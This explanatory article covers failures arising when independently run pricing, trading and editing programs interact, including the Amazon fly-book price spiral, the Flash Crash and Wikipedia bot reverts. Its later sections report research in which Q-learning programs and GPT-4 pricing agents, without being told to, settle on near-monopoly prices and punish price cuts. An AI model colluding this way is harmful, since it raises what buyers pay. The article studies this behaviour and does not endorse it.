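# Systemic failures from interacting, independently deployed narrow algorithms

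## How separate programs come to depend on one another in a shared market

Systemic failures of interacting algorithms are harmful outcomes caused by the combined behaviour of several programs, each built for one narrow task and run by a different owner. The best-documented examples come from markets, where programs set prices and place or cancel orders, mostly without a person reviewing each decision. The owners do not plan or test their software together, and many do not know that the others exist. Their programs still affect one another because they all act on the same market. This raises the question of whether programs that are each safe because they are narrow are also safe in combination.

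A narrow algorithm is a program built for one limited task, such as setting a price or executing an order. A bookseller's pricing program is narrow in several ways. It keeps one price up to date, its only inputs are the prices rival sellers have posted, and it can only change its owner's price. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen inferred from one such program's prices that once a day it set its price at 0.9983 times a competitor's, just low enough to be the cheapest.

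Trading programs often have a further bound, a position limit, which caps how much of an asset they may hold or owe. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission against a large broker, describes a $2 million limit that Knight had set on one of its internal accounts. No software enforced the limit, so Knight kept sending orders after the account had exceeded it. Even a bound that software enforces restricts only the program itself, not how other people's programs respond to its trades.

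### The market as the connection

Two programs with no direct link can still affect each other through a shared environment, such as a market or website in which both act. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) distinguishes direct interaction, in which components observe or communicate with one another, from indirect interaction, in which one component changes the environment and another reacts to the change. One of its examples of indirect interaction is the fading scent trail that an insect leaves for others to follow. In a market, programs interact indirectly when one changes prices, volumes or queues of waiting orders and another uses those figures as input.

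If the second program's reaction then changes an input of the first, the two form a feedback loop. Some reactions dampen the original change, as when a program buys because a price has fallen. Others reinforce it, as when a program sells because a price has fallen. Darius and colleagues expect a system to settle down when it contains both kinds of reaction and to become unstable when it contains only one. In a chapter of *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets* (2011), a working paper commissioned by the British government, Zigrand, Cliff and Hendershott singled out self-reinforcing loops as a main way computer trading can destabilise a market. They added that such loops can run through well-intentioned controls, including firms' own risk-management systems.

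### An order book in small numbers

Electronic exchanges typically keep an order book, the list of waiting offers to buy and sell. A trader who names a price and is willing to wait places a limit order, which joins the list. A trader who wants to deal at once sends a market order, which the exchange matches with the best prices on the list. Most exchanges fill the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest, according to *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015). Here is an invented book for the shares of one company:

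| Price | Shares that buyers are waiting to buy | Shares that sellers are waiting to sell |
|---|---|---|
| $10.02 | | 400 |
| $10.01 | | 200 |
| $10.00 | 300 | |
| $9.99 | 400 | |
| $9.98 | 500 | |
| $9.95 | 800 | |

The best bid is the highest price any buyer will pay, here $10.00, and the best offer is the lowest price any seller will take, here $10.01. Market depth is the quantity waiting near the current price. On the buying side, 1,200 shares are waiting within two cents of the best bid.

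Suppose a fund sends a market order to sell 1,000 shares. The order fills the bids for 300 shares at $10.00 and 400 at $9.99, then takes 300 of the 500 shares bid for at $9.98. The fund receives $9,990, and the best bid is now $9.98. The price fell two cents without any news about the company, because the order was larger than the number of shares bid for at $10.00.

The same sale lowers the price more when the order book holds fewer bids. If the buyers at $9.99 and $9.98 cancel just before the order arrives, the fund sells 300 shares at $10.00 and the other 700 at $9.95, and the best bid drops by five cents. A cancellation can also move the price without a trade. If only the buyers at $10.00 cancel, the best bid falls to $9.99.

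In the next example, the book is full again, but there is a second program, whose owner has never heard of the fund. It holds 600 shares and has a stop-loss order, a standing instruction to sell them if the price falls to $9.98. The fund's sale triggers that order. The second program sells 200 shares at $9.98, which uses up the bids at that price, and 400 at $9.95. The best bid has now fallen five cents, and the fund's own order caused only two cents of that fall. A third program, with instructions to sell one share for every ten that traded in the past minute, counts 1,600 shares and sends an order to sell 160 more. All three programs followed their owners' instructions, with the second reacting to price and the third to volume.

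Liquidity is the ease of trading a large quantity without moving the price much. Depth, the quantity of orders waiting to be filled, is an obvious but imperfect measure of it. CME Group's *Reassessing Liquidity Beyond Order Book Depth* examines the E-mini, a contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies that trades on CME's own exchange. On 7 April 2025, amid turmoil over new US tariffs, depth was 68% lower than in the previous week, yet trading volume was about double its first-quarter average. CME attributes this to market makers replacing their orders faster when trading is heavy, so that fewer waiting orders can support a large volume of trades.

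CME has an interest in describing its market as liquid, but its own figures show that liquidity worsened. Trading about $59 million within one second at the opening cost roughly 0.054% of the amount, up from 0.021% three weeks earlier. The point about replacement still holds. A seller depends on both the orders now in the book and the orders that will refill it, and other firms' programs determine whether those new orders arrive.

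### What the different trading programs do

An execution algorithm splits a large order into small ones and sends them to market over time. If the fund in the example had sold 100 shares every few minutes, new buyers could have arrived between the sales. The designer can tie the pace to the clock, the price or the volume that everyone else is trading. If the pace is tied to price or volume, the algorithm's behaviour depends on other programs.

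A market maker continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the small gap between the two prices. It can lose money in a falling market, where it keeps buying shares that are worth less a minute later, so market makers keep their positions small. A high-frequency trader, or HFT, is a firm whose programs trade very fast and in large volume, holding only small positions for short periods. Some HFTs do much the same job as market makers, but the two groups can behave quite differently.

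In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues analysed records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May 2010, made by more than 15,000 accounts. The E-mini market has no official market makers, so they sorted the accounts by how much each one traded and how closely it kept to a small position. On the first three days, about 15 high-frequency trader (HFT) accounts made up 34% of trading volume, and 189 market makers made up another 10%. In the same second that the price fell, market makers tended to be buying and HFTs tended to be selling, so HFTs were not just faster market makers. They connect this pattern to a theory in which the fastest traders act on a signal before slower ones can update their prices.

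Both the HFTs and the market makers held small positions relative to the market. Over the four days, the HFTs together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never more than 1,500. At around $50,000 a contract, those positions were worth about $200 million and $75 million, in a market where about 2.4 million contracts changed hands on an ordinary day. Keeping positions small is prudent for each firm, but it limits how much selling these firms can absorb before they stop buying, and no rule in the E-mini market required them to continue.

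Arbitrage, which is buying in one market and selling in another to profit from a price gap, links programs that trade different things. A futures contract fixes a price today for settlement on a later date. The E-mini is a futures contract that pays out in cash according to the level of the S&P 500 on its expiry date. An exchange-traded fund, or ETF, is a fund whose shares trade on an exchange, and several ETFs hold shares of the companies in the S&P 500. The prices of the E-mini and an S&P 500 ETF should therefore move together. If a burst of selling pushes the E-mini down by 1% and the ETF does not move, an arbitrageur's program buys the E-mini and sells the ETF until the gap closes. On most days this is useful because it keeps prices consistent. But it also turns selling of futures into selling of ETFs and company shares, which affects traders who do not trade futures.

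### Component failure and interaction failure

Engineers met this kind of problem before traders did. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 during its descent to the planet. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) explains that the landing legs produced a burst of spurious signals when they unfolded, as expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the onboard software shut down the descent engines, and the lander crashed even though the legs and the software had both met their requirements.

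Leveson defines a failure as a component not performing its intended function, as specified in its requirements. By that definition nothing on the lander failed, and more reliable parts would not have saved it. The same distinction applies to markets, where a component failure is a program violating its specification, and an interaction failure is a harmful outcome that occurs even though every program meets its specification.

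The lander had a design team that was responsible for the whole craft and could, in principle, have caught the problem. Leveson's remedy, which is to find the unsafe interactions in the design and remove them, relies on such a team. A market of independently deployed programs has none, because separate owners build and run them without coordinating. The exchange and the regulator come closest, but neither wrote the programs.

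In April 2011 the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers drove the listed price of a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, to $23,698,655.93. The biologist Michael Eisen found that each program set its price from the other's, and that neither checked whether the result made sense.

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US shares lost about $800 billion in value within minutes and regained almost all of it within half an hour. An execution algorithm was selling a very large number of E-mini contracts in a nervous market, but Chilton (2010), a commissioner of the US futures regulator, said in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

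On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's order router, the program that passes customers' orders to exchanges, sent out millions of orders while handling 212 small ones. The firm eventually lost more than $460 million. This began as a component failure. The SEC traced it to defective old code, still present on one of eight servers, that kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

The other two cases did not obviously begin with a component failure, though this is debatable. A pricing rule with no upper limit looks like bad design even in isolation. The algorithm in the Flash Crash is harder to judge. According to a statement quoted by Benefits Canada, a trade magazine, it was meant to limit its effect on the market by keeping to about 9% of trading volume. That is a sensible precaution as long as large quantities are easy to sell when volume is heavy, but that afternoon they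 were not. Whether a mistaken assumption about the market counts as a fault in the program depends on how much a specification should cover. The definition used here takes the specification as its owner wrote it, so the distinction helps locate the cause but does not settle who is to blame.

It also describes only how a failure starts. Knight's faulty router moved the prices of dozens of shares, and other traders, whose software was working properly, traded at those prices.

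The distinction matters for testing. After the Knight case, the SEC official Daniel Hawke urged brokers to go through each component of their systems and ask what would happen if it malfunctioned (Finextra, *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*). That is good advice for preventing another failure like Knight's, but it would not have helped the two booksellers, whose programs could have passed any test against their own rules.

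Leveson argues that reliable parts do not guarantee a safe whole, but this does not mean that a market full of narrow programs is usually dangerous. Zigrand and colleagues reviewed the research in 2011 and found no direct evidence that high-frequency trading had made prices more volatile, although they warned that the data were poor and that much of the growth in such trading had coincided with the financial crisis. The danger they identified arises only in specific circumstances, chiefly when a small change feeds back on itself and grows.

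## How two pricing programs drove a book to $23.7 million

In April 2011 a researcher in Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy an extra copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, which was published in 1992 and was out of print. Amazon listed 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen at first thought this was a joke, but the two sellers of the new copies, profnath and bordeebook, were large and apparently legitimate businesses with thousands of customer ratings.

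The next day both new copies were priced at nearly $2.8 million, less than $5,000 apart. By the end of that day bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57, which was 1.270589 times profnath's price. The ratio was the same as the day before, so Eisen kept watching and worked out the full pattern. Each day profnath reset its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook raised its own to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. According to CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011), he followed the two listings from 8 to 18 April.

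### What each seller may have wanted

Neither seller explained its pricing rule, and neither they nor Amazon answered CNN's questions, so the sellers' motives can only be inferred. Profnath presumably had a copy to sell and wanted to undercut its rival.

Bordeebook's reason for charging more than profnath is harder to see. Eisen thought bordeebook probably did not have the book. If a customer ordered it, bordeebook would buy profnath's copy and send it on, and the 27% markup would cover the cost and leave a profit. He also considered that bordeebook might be relying on its much larger number of good ratings, since some buyers pay extra for a seller they trust.

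Some evidence supports both readings. *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2016) studied the sellers of 1,641 popular products and identified 543 who were probably using pricing programs. Amazon often made these sellers the default choice on a product's page even when they were not the cheapest. A low price mattered most for winning that position, but customer ratings also counted.

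Some sellers also list books they don't have. In *How Bots Seized Control of My Pricing Strategy*, Bueno describes finding his own $14.95 children's book on Amazon for $55.63. The seller was unlikely to have a copy, because the printer made each one to order, and Bueno concluded that the seller planned to buy from Amazon if anyone placed an order. This evidence makes Eisen's explanation plausible, though it doesn't show what bordeebook was doing.

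### The arithmetic of the spiral

Suppose bordeebook's price is P at the start of a round. Profnath posts 0.9983 × P, and bordeebook then posts 1.270589 times that, or about 1.2684 × P. The multiplier 1.2684 is the loop gain, the factor by which a change grows or shrinks in one full round. After n rounds bordeebook's price is about P × 1.2684ⁿ, so it rises about 27% a round and doubles roughly every three rounds.

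The recorded prices fit this almost exactly. Eight rounds multiply a price by about 6.7008, which takes $3,536,675.57 to about $23,698,700. That is less than $50 above the 18 April peak of $23,698,655.93, and rounding in the two multipliers could explain the difference.

The prices were already in the millions when Eisen first saw them. At one round a day, the price would take 51 rounds to rise from $135 to the peak, so the spiral could have started about seven weeks earlier, in late February. At first it would have added only $30 or $40 a day, which is not an unusual price change for an out-of-print textbook.

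Either rule produces a sensible price when the rival's price is fixed. If the rival charges $40, profnath's rule sets a price of $39.93 and bordeebook's sets $50.82, and neither price changes after that.

Having the only multiplier above 1 does not by itself put bordeebook at fault, because resellers normally charge more than they pay. If Eisen is right that bordeebook did not have the book in stock, it was treating profnath's price as a cost, and its rule would have worked if that cost had not depended on bordeebook's own price. That dependence was written into profnath's program and could not be detected from bordeebook's program alone.

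### What other rules would have done

The first row of this table is the real case, and the others are invented variations on it.

| Profnath's rule | Bordeebook's rule | Loop gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9983 × rival's price | 1.270589 × rival's price | 1.2684 | Both prices rise 27% a round |
| 0.9983 × rival's price | 0.9983 × rival's price | 0.9966 | Both prices fall by half about every 200 rounds |
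| 0.9 × rival's price | Rival's price plus $4 | 0.9 | Prices settle at $36 and $40 |
| Same as rival's price | Rival's price plus $4 | 1 | Both prices rise $4 a round |
| 0.9983 × rival's price, up to $200 | 1.270589 × rival's price | 1.2684 below the cap, 0 once it binds | Prices stop at $200 and $254.12 |

When the loop gain is below 1, each round of repricing has a smaller effect than the one before. To bring the gain below 1 against bordeebook's 27% markup, profnath would have had to undercut bordeebook by more than 21%, which no seller would do just to be the cheapest.

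Adding a fixed cost, such as $4 for postage, changes where the prices end up. In the third row, bordeebook's price settles at $40, where profnath's 10% discount exactly cancels the $4 that bordeebook adds. If bordeebook starts at $100, profnath posts $90 and bordeebook then posts $94. Bordeebook's distance from $40 has shrunk from $60 to $54, and it keeps shrinking by a tenth each round. When the loop gain is 1 or more, adding a fixed cost means the prices never settle.

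A fixed dollar discount can make the outcome depend on the starting price. Suppose profnath undercuts bordeebook by $10 and bordeebook keeps its real markup. Prices hold steady if bordeebook starts at $46.96, keep rising if it starts higher, and keep falling if it starts lower.

A cap on either program stops both, because the other program sets its price as a multiple of the capped one. Victor Rosenman, the head of a company that sells pricing software, told CNN that sellers can easily avoid such spirals by setting upper and lower limits, and called not doing so "a very basic mistake". Rosenman was describing a competitor's product, but the arithmetic supports his claim. With a loop gain of 1.2684, however, the price still climbs to the cap and stays there, so a cap of $10,000 would have left the book priced at $10,000.

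### The small-gain theorem

In control engineering, the small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, generalizes the rule that a loop gain below 1 is safe. It applies to two systems connected so that each one's output feeds into the other. A system's gain is the largest factor by which it can magnify its input. If each system is stable by itself and the product of their gains is less than 1, the loop is stable, meaning that a limited disturbance can cause only a limited response. The systems can be far more complicated than a single multiplication, and they can change over time, as long as their gains stay within these limits.

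The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that fails it may still be stable. With the price cap, for example, the booksellers' gains still multiply to 1.2684 over the full range of prices, so the theorem does not guarantee stability, yet the cap keeps both prices bounded. A loop with a large gain can also be stable if its reactions oppose the original change. The theorem does not cover this case because its condition depends only on the size of a reaction, not its direction.

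Stability also doesn't mean that the result is good. Two sellers who keep undercutting each other satisfy the theorem's condition while their prices fall towards zero. Checking the condition requires knowing both gains, and each bookseller had chosen only its own. The other's was not hard to find, though, since Eisen worked out both from the public prices within days.

### Why cheaper copies did not stop it, and how it ended

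A used copy was available for about $35, but that price does not seem to have affected what either program set for a new one. The two new prices stayed at exact multiples of each other, which would not have happened if a third price had influenced them.

Competition usually keeps prices down because sellers who charge too much lose sales, but the programs did not react to lost sales either. An unsold listing cost a seller almost nothing. Chen and colleagues describe a fee schedule from a few years later in which only sellers with more than 2 million listings paid a listing fee, at $0.0005 per item a month. Another new copy at a normal price might have broken the loop, if profnath's program was following the cheapest new copy rather than bordeebook in particular. But the book was out of print, and no such copy appeared while Eisen was watching.

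On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23. Eisen assumed somebody had finally noticed. Bordeebook's price soon fell to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's, so its pricing rule was evidently still running.

The price began to climb again because whoever cut it in April had not removed the cause. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports a price of $237.19 on 23 April, and CNN found a new copy at $976.98 two days later. Six daily rounds of repricing from $134.97 would have reached only about $562, so by then the programs were probably reacting more than once a day, or somebody had changed a multiplier.

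Only Amazon could see both sellers' listings and act on them. One of its own tools avoids this kind of loop. According to Chen and colleagues, it lets a seller match the lowest competing offer once and does not respond if that offer changes again. Amazon also appears to check for some extreme prices now. In *Bots Exploit 1-Minute Pricing Error*, a thread on its forum for sellers, one participant reports that Amazon immediately hides a listing when a typo turns 5.99 into 599.00. Such a check catches a sudden jump, but whether it would catch a price that rises 27% a day depends on what Amazon compares the price with.

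### Later spirals, up and down

Absurd book prices have continued to appear, but it is hard to tell which came from a spiral. *Algorithmic book pricing and its implications*, from the old-book search site viaLibri, reports out-of-print textbooks at prices that sometimes reached six figures. viaLibri's *Thoughts on Amazon’s $2630.52 Bodice Ripper* describes a used romance novel whose price was "almost certainly" the result of flawed repricing programs.

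A former Amazon employee quoted there said instead that some sellers set extreme prices on purpose to make a book look scarce. viaLibri doubts this, because anyone can search online and see how many copies are for sale. The objection is reasonable, but it does not establish that two programs were reacting to each other, which would require a series of prices like Eisen's.

The evidence is better for programs pushing prices down. After Bueno's book was listed at $55.63, other sellers' programs joined in and undercut one another until their prices were below retail. The sellers apparently hoped to make up the difference on shipping. Amazon's price-matching program then cut Amazon's price by 28%, to $10.76. Bueno lost nothing, because Amazon absorbed the discount.

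Amazon seems to have had the same problem on a larger scale. According to a book by the journalist Jason Del Rey, quoted in GeekWire, Amazon's pricing tool would repeatedly cut a price to match a competitor's, in what insiders called a "death spiral". MediaPost, citing former employees interviewed by the Wall Street Journal, describes a case in which the price got stuck. The retailer Target would put an item on sale, and Amazon and other competitors would match it. When Target's sale ended, the others stayed at the low price because they were still matching each other. Such a loop has a gain of exactly 1, so if nobody adds a cost, the price stays wherever the last change left it.

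Amazon told Fortune (2023) that it built a program called Project Nessie to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low. But the US Federal Trade Commission, in its antitrust case against the company, describes Nessie as a means of raising prices. Del Rey and the former employees also describe the downward price spirals, so Amazon is not the only source for them.

A fault in one program can also make prices fall suddenly, without a spiral. Splinter's *How to not get screwed on Amazon* describes a glitch in December 2014, when one popular repricing program cut the prices of thousands of items to as little as a cent. This was a component failure, and it would have done the same damage if no rival had reacted.

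It is unclear how often ordinary pricing programs destabilise each other. Chen and colleagues found that prices were more volatile for products with algorithmic sellers, but those sellers may prefer products whose prices already move a lot. The study also covered only best-selling products, which tend to have many competing sellers. The fly book had two new copies and very few buyers, so a price spiral could run for weeks without anyone noticing.

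### Wikipedia's bots

Programs can also get caught in loops outside of pricing. Volunteers run thousands of bots on Wikipedia to do repetitive work such as fixing links. Sometimes one bot reverts another's edit, restoring the previous version of the page.

*Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) counted these reverts in 13 language editions over Wikipedia's first ten years, using a list of 1,549 bots. On the English edition, each bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over the decade, compared with 24 times on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese one. Human editors of the English edition reverted one another only 3 times on average, but bots make far more edits, and reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's.

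Tsvetkova and colleagues interpreted the reverts as disagreements, some lasting for years, between bots whose owners had no formal way to coordinate. Most of them involved bots that maintained links between language editions. Wikipedia moved those links to a central database in 2013, and the researchers believed this had ended the conflict.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, disputed that most reverts between Wikipedia bots were conflict. They collected 924,945 such reverts from seven language editions up to the end of 2016, of which 561,936 were on encyclopedia articles. In 93.9% of the article cases, the reverted bot never reverted back. The median delay before a revert was 62 days, which is long for a conflict.

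When an editor renames an article, bots update the old addresses that redirect to it. If another editor later restores the original name, bots change the addresses back, and the logs record this as one bot reverting another. In one such case, the two bots were running identical code, and the only disagreement was between people over how to punctuate "Japan–United States relations". Redirects and links between languages made up 95.8% of the reverts on articles.

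Geiger and Halfaker estimated that no more than 4% of the article reverts were genuine conflict, and probably about 0.5%. The lower figure counts only cases where the same two bots clashed more than once on a page within 180 days and the edits did not match a known type of routine work. Both researchers had long contributed to Wikipedia and had worked for the foundation behind it, so they were not neutral about how well Wikipedia governs its bots. Their classification also relied on bots' descriptions of their own edits, which can be wrong. But they checked random samples by hand and published their data and code. Their explanation is more convincing than the original one because it is based on what the edits did rather than on a count of reverts.

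Some of the conflicts between bots were real. From April 2010 to October 2012, a bot called Mathbot added links to lists of mathematical topics in a long format. Every month or two, FrescoBot shortened them, and Mathbot's next daily update restored the long version. The bots went back and forth 41 times. Both worked as their owners had programmed them to, so this was an interaction failure, though a harmless one. Each round only restored an earlier version of the page, so the effect did not grow as the book's price did.

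In July 2016, a bug caused Cyberbot II to delete parts of references it was supposed to repair, and AnomieBOT kept putting them back. The two bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages before Cyberbot II's owner switched it off and fixed the bug.

In every real conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined, Wikipedia's editors had already found and resolved the problem, although the Mathbot case took them more than two years. Such conflicts are easier to find and resolve on Wikipedia than on Amazon. A bot needs approval for a specific task before it can edit articles, its owner has to answer complaints, and any administrator can block it.

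## Learning programs that reach high prices without agreeing

The two booksellers' programs followed fixed rules and reached a price absurd enough for somebody to notice. Programs that learn by trial and error can cause a problem that is harder to notice. Each one adjusts its price to raise its owner's profit, and together they may settle at prices that look normal but are higher than competition would allow. Buyers pay more, but nothing crashes and the sellers earn more, so the sellers have no reason to switch the programs off.

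In economics, tacit collusion means that sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement. Competition law typically targets only explicit agreements, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They count high prices as collusion only if the sellers sustain them by punishing price cuts, because high prices could also come from programs that have failed to find the most profitable price.

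### The temptation to undercut

Calvano and colleagues simulated a market with two sellers whose products are similar but not identical. In every period both sellers set a price at the same moment, and each product costs 1 to supply. Taking the units as dollars and assuming 100 potential customers, seller 1's sales are:

100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and the final 1 represents customers who buy neither product. The formula gives these profits per period:

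| Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22.2 | $22.2 |
| $1.93 | $1.93 | $33.7 | $33.7 |
| $1.66 | $1.93 | $41.3 | $19.8 |

When both sellers charge $1.47, neither can gain by changing only its own price. This is the competitive outcome, also called the Nash equilibrium. A monopolist who owned both products would charge about $1.93. Two separate sellers would both like to be at that price, but each could earn $41.3 for one period by cutting to $1.66 while the other stayed at $1.93. Both would cut if they set prices only once. Over repeated periods, a cut can lose a seller more money than it gains, but only if the other seller responds.

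### How Q-learning works

Q-learning is a simple method by which a program learns from experience which action pays best in each situation. The program starts with no knowledge of the market. It needs three things:

- The state is what the program knows about the current situation. In this experiment it is the pair of prices from the previous period. Each seller can choose among 15 prices, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states.
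- The action is the price the program sets next.
- The reward is the profit it earns in that period.

The program keeps a table with one entry for every combination of state and action, 3,375 in all. Each entry, written Q(s, a), estimates the total profit that will follow from charging price a in state s and choosing well afterwards. Later profits count for slightly less than immediate ones.

In each period the program looks up the current state and usually picks the price with the highest entry. Sometimes it explores, which means that it picks a price at random. All its choices are random at first, and the share of random choices shrinks over time. Once it has seen its profit and the new state, it updates the single entry it has just used:

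new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q in the new state]

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets. The discount factor δ is how much a dollar in the next period is worth now. Calvano and colleagues mostly used 0.15 for α and 0.95 for δ.

Suppose both sellers have been charging $1.93, and the table's entry for cutting to $1.66 is 600. The program tries the cut and earns $41.3. But the rival is about to respond, and the best entry for the new state is only 560. The updated entry for the cut is 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (41.3 + 0.95 × 560), or about 596, so it falls even though the cut earned more than the usual $33.7 that period. Earning $33.7 every period forever is worth about 674, so a program that has learned both values will leave its price at $1.93.

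Nothing in the formula refers to a competitor. The rival's behaviour affects the table only through the profits and states that follow each price.

### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, with 1,000 sessions for each. A session ended when neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. They measured the result by the profit gain:

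profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means full competition and 100% means perfect collusion. Across all the combinations, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the setting they studied most closely it was 85%, which in the example above means a profit of about $32 per seller instead of $22. The gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

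To find out what kept prices high, they waited until the programs had finished learning, then forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other program kept using the strategy it had learned. When both had been charging $1.78, the other program cut its price in the next period by about 13%, to roughly $1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The program forced to cut its price lost 3–4% of its discounted profits on average, and more than 95% of such cuts were unprofitable.

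Neither program contains an instruction to punish, so "punishment" describes the pattern. The description seems right because, after a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices still further in the next period. That would be odd if the prices were just drifting back to a resting point.

### Objections to the simulations

Some critics suspect that the high prices result from a failure to learn. Calvano and colleagues took this seriously because Waltman and Kaymak found in 2008 that Q-learning programs held back output, and so raised prices, even when they had no memory or gave no weight to future profits. Such programs cannot be deterring price cuts, because they either have no record of a cut or give no weight to its later consequences.

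Calvano and colleagues ran similar checks and got a different answer. Without memory, their programs priced almost competitively. When they lowered δ to 0.35, so that future profits hardly mattered, the profit gain dropped to 16%, and up to 12 points of that could come from having only 15 prices to choose from. They also calculated the best reply to each rival's final strategy. In about half the sessions both programs had learned it, and the average loss from missing it was only 0.2%. These results are good evidence that these particular programs were colluding in the strict sense.

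The training time is a bigger problem. With mid-range settings, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average, which is about eight years for sellers who reprice every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation first. To test the second idea, they paired trained programs with new partners. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. This only partly answers the objection, because the new partners had trained in the same simulated market with the same method, and a real firm could not count on either.

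The result also depends on the learning method. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, cite later research in which Q-learning's high prices depended on how the programs explore and whether both sellers use the same program. They also paired seven other learning methods in a market where the cheaper seller wins every customer. After 10 million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings were at or near the competitive price. The clearest exception was a pair of programs using UCB, which kept prices close to the maximum allowed. UCB is a method that favours options it has tried too rarely to rule out.

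Calvano and colleagues also tested identical products, which make undercutting more tempting, and the profit gain was still above 77%. The different market therefore doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. The choice of algorithm seems to matter a great deal, and firms rarely disclose which one they use.

### Fixed rules that run at different speeds

The economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showed in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2021) that prices can also rise without learning or punishment, simply because one firm's pricing program reacts faster than its rival's.

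An invented example shows why. Two shops sell competing products that cost them nothing to supply. Each shop's daily sales are 28 units, minus 3 for every dollar of its own price, plus 2 for every dollar of the other's. If both set their prices at the same time, the competitive price is $7 and each earns $147 a day.

Now one shop installs a program that resets its price every hour to whatever earns the most given the other shop's current price. For these sales figures, that is (28 + 2 × the other shop's price) ÷ 6. The other shop's manager, who changes the price once a week, knows that the program will follow any cut within the hour and win back some of the customers. The program will also follow any increase, so the manager has less reason to cut the price than before and more reason to raise it.

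The slow shop earns the most by charging $8, and the program then charges $7.33. Both prices are above $7, and both shops earn more ($149 for the slow one and $161 for the fast one). Unlike the booksellers' prices, these settle immediately, because the slow shop does not keep reacting.

An investigator who searched the fast program for a strategy of punishing price cuts would find only a formula for the most profitable reply, which any competitor would want. High prices from this program are therefore harder to regulate than those from Q-learning, and a ban on learning programs would not apply to it.

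### German petrol stations

Simulations cannot show whether this happens in real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) looked for it at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017.

Assad, Clark and colleagues explained in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (2022) that they did not know which stations had bought the software, because information about firms' pricing technology is rarely available. They inferred adoption from detailed price records. For each station, they looked for structural breaks (dates when a statistical pattern changes abruptly) in signs of automated pricing, such as how often the station changed its price. Most of the breaks fell around the time the software became widely available, which suggests that the method was detecting adoption.

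A simple before-and-after comparison could still mislead, because a station might buy software in response to local market changes that would have raised its margins anyway. The study therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations. A headquarters decides for hundreds of stations at once, so conditions around any one station should have little influence on the decision. This method fails if the adopting brands changed something else at the same time.

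In the working-paper version of the study, Assad and her co-authors estimate that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only where a station had local competitors. The margin is the gap between the selling price and the station's cost, so the price at the pump rose by a much smaller percentage. In areas with exactly two stations, average margins did not change when only one station adopted but rose by 28% when both did.

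Margins rose only where programs faced other programs, which suggests that competition weakened. Better demand prediction alone should also have helped stations that had no competitors or whose rivals had not adopted the software. But the result does not show how competition weakened. The programs might have learned to punish price cuts, or they might have followed fixed rules that had a similar effect.

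### When rivals use the same vendor

Another possible explanation is that neighbouring stations used the same software, not separately designed programs. The economist Harrington (2024) notes that stations across Germany widely adopted software from one company, a2i Systems.

A vendor that serves several competitors can design one pricing rule with its effect on all of them in mind, and may also be able to combine their private data. In what lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, a common supplier (the hub) coordinates a cartel among its customers (the spokes). The customers need not talk to one another, but somebody designed the link between them, and investigators can ask that person what the software was meant to do.

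In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, nobody plays that role. Both programs use the same method, but each has its own table and learns only from its own experience. Stations that buy the same product and run it separately are an intermediate case. The German price data cannot distinguish between these possibilities, so the petrol study is stronger evidence that pricing software can weaken competition than that independent programs learn to collude.

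### Language models as price setters

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, avoid the long training that makes Q-learning impractical. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each run lasted only 300 periods. In each period, the model received written instructions, the results of the last 100 periods and the plans it had written in the previous period. The two firms' models could communicate only through their prices, and nobody told them to collude or to avoid price wars.

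Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions that both made long-run profit the top priority. One also warned against actions that would "undermine profitability", while the other mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. In 21 runs with each version, both led to prices above the competitive level in the last 50 periods. The version with the warning led to considerably higher prices, with total profits close to those of a monopoly. A shop owner could easily write either version without intending any difference.

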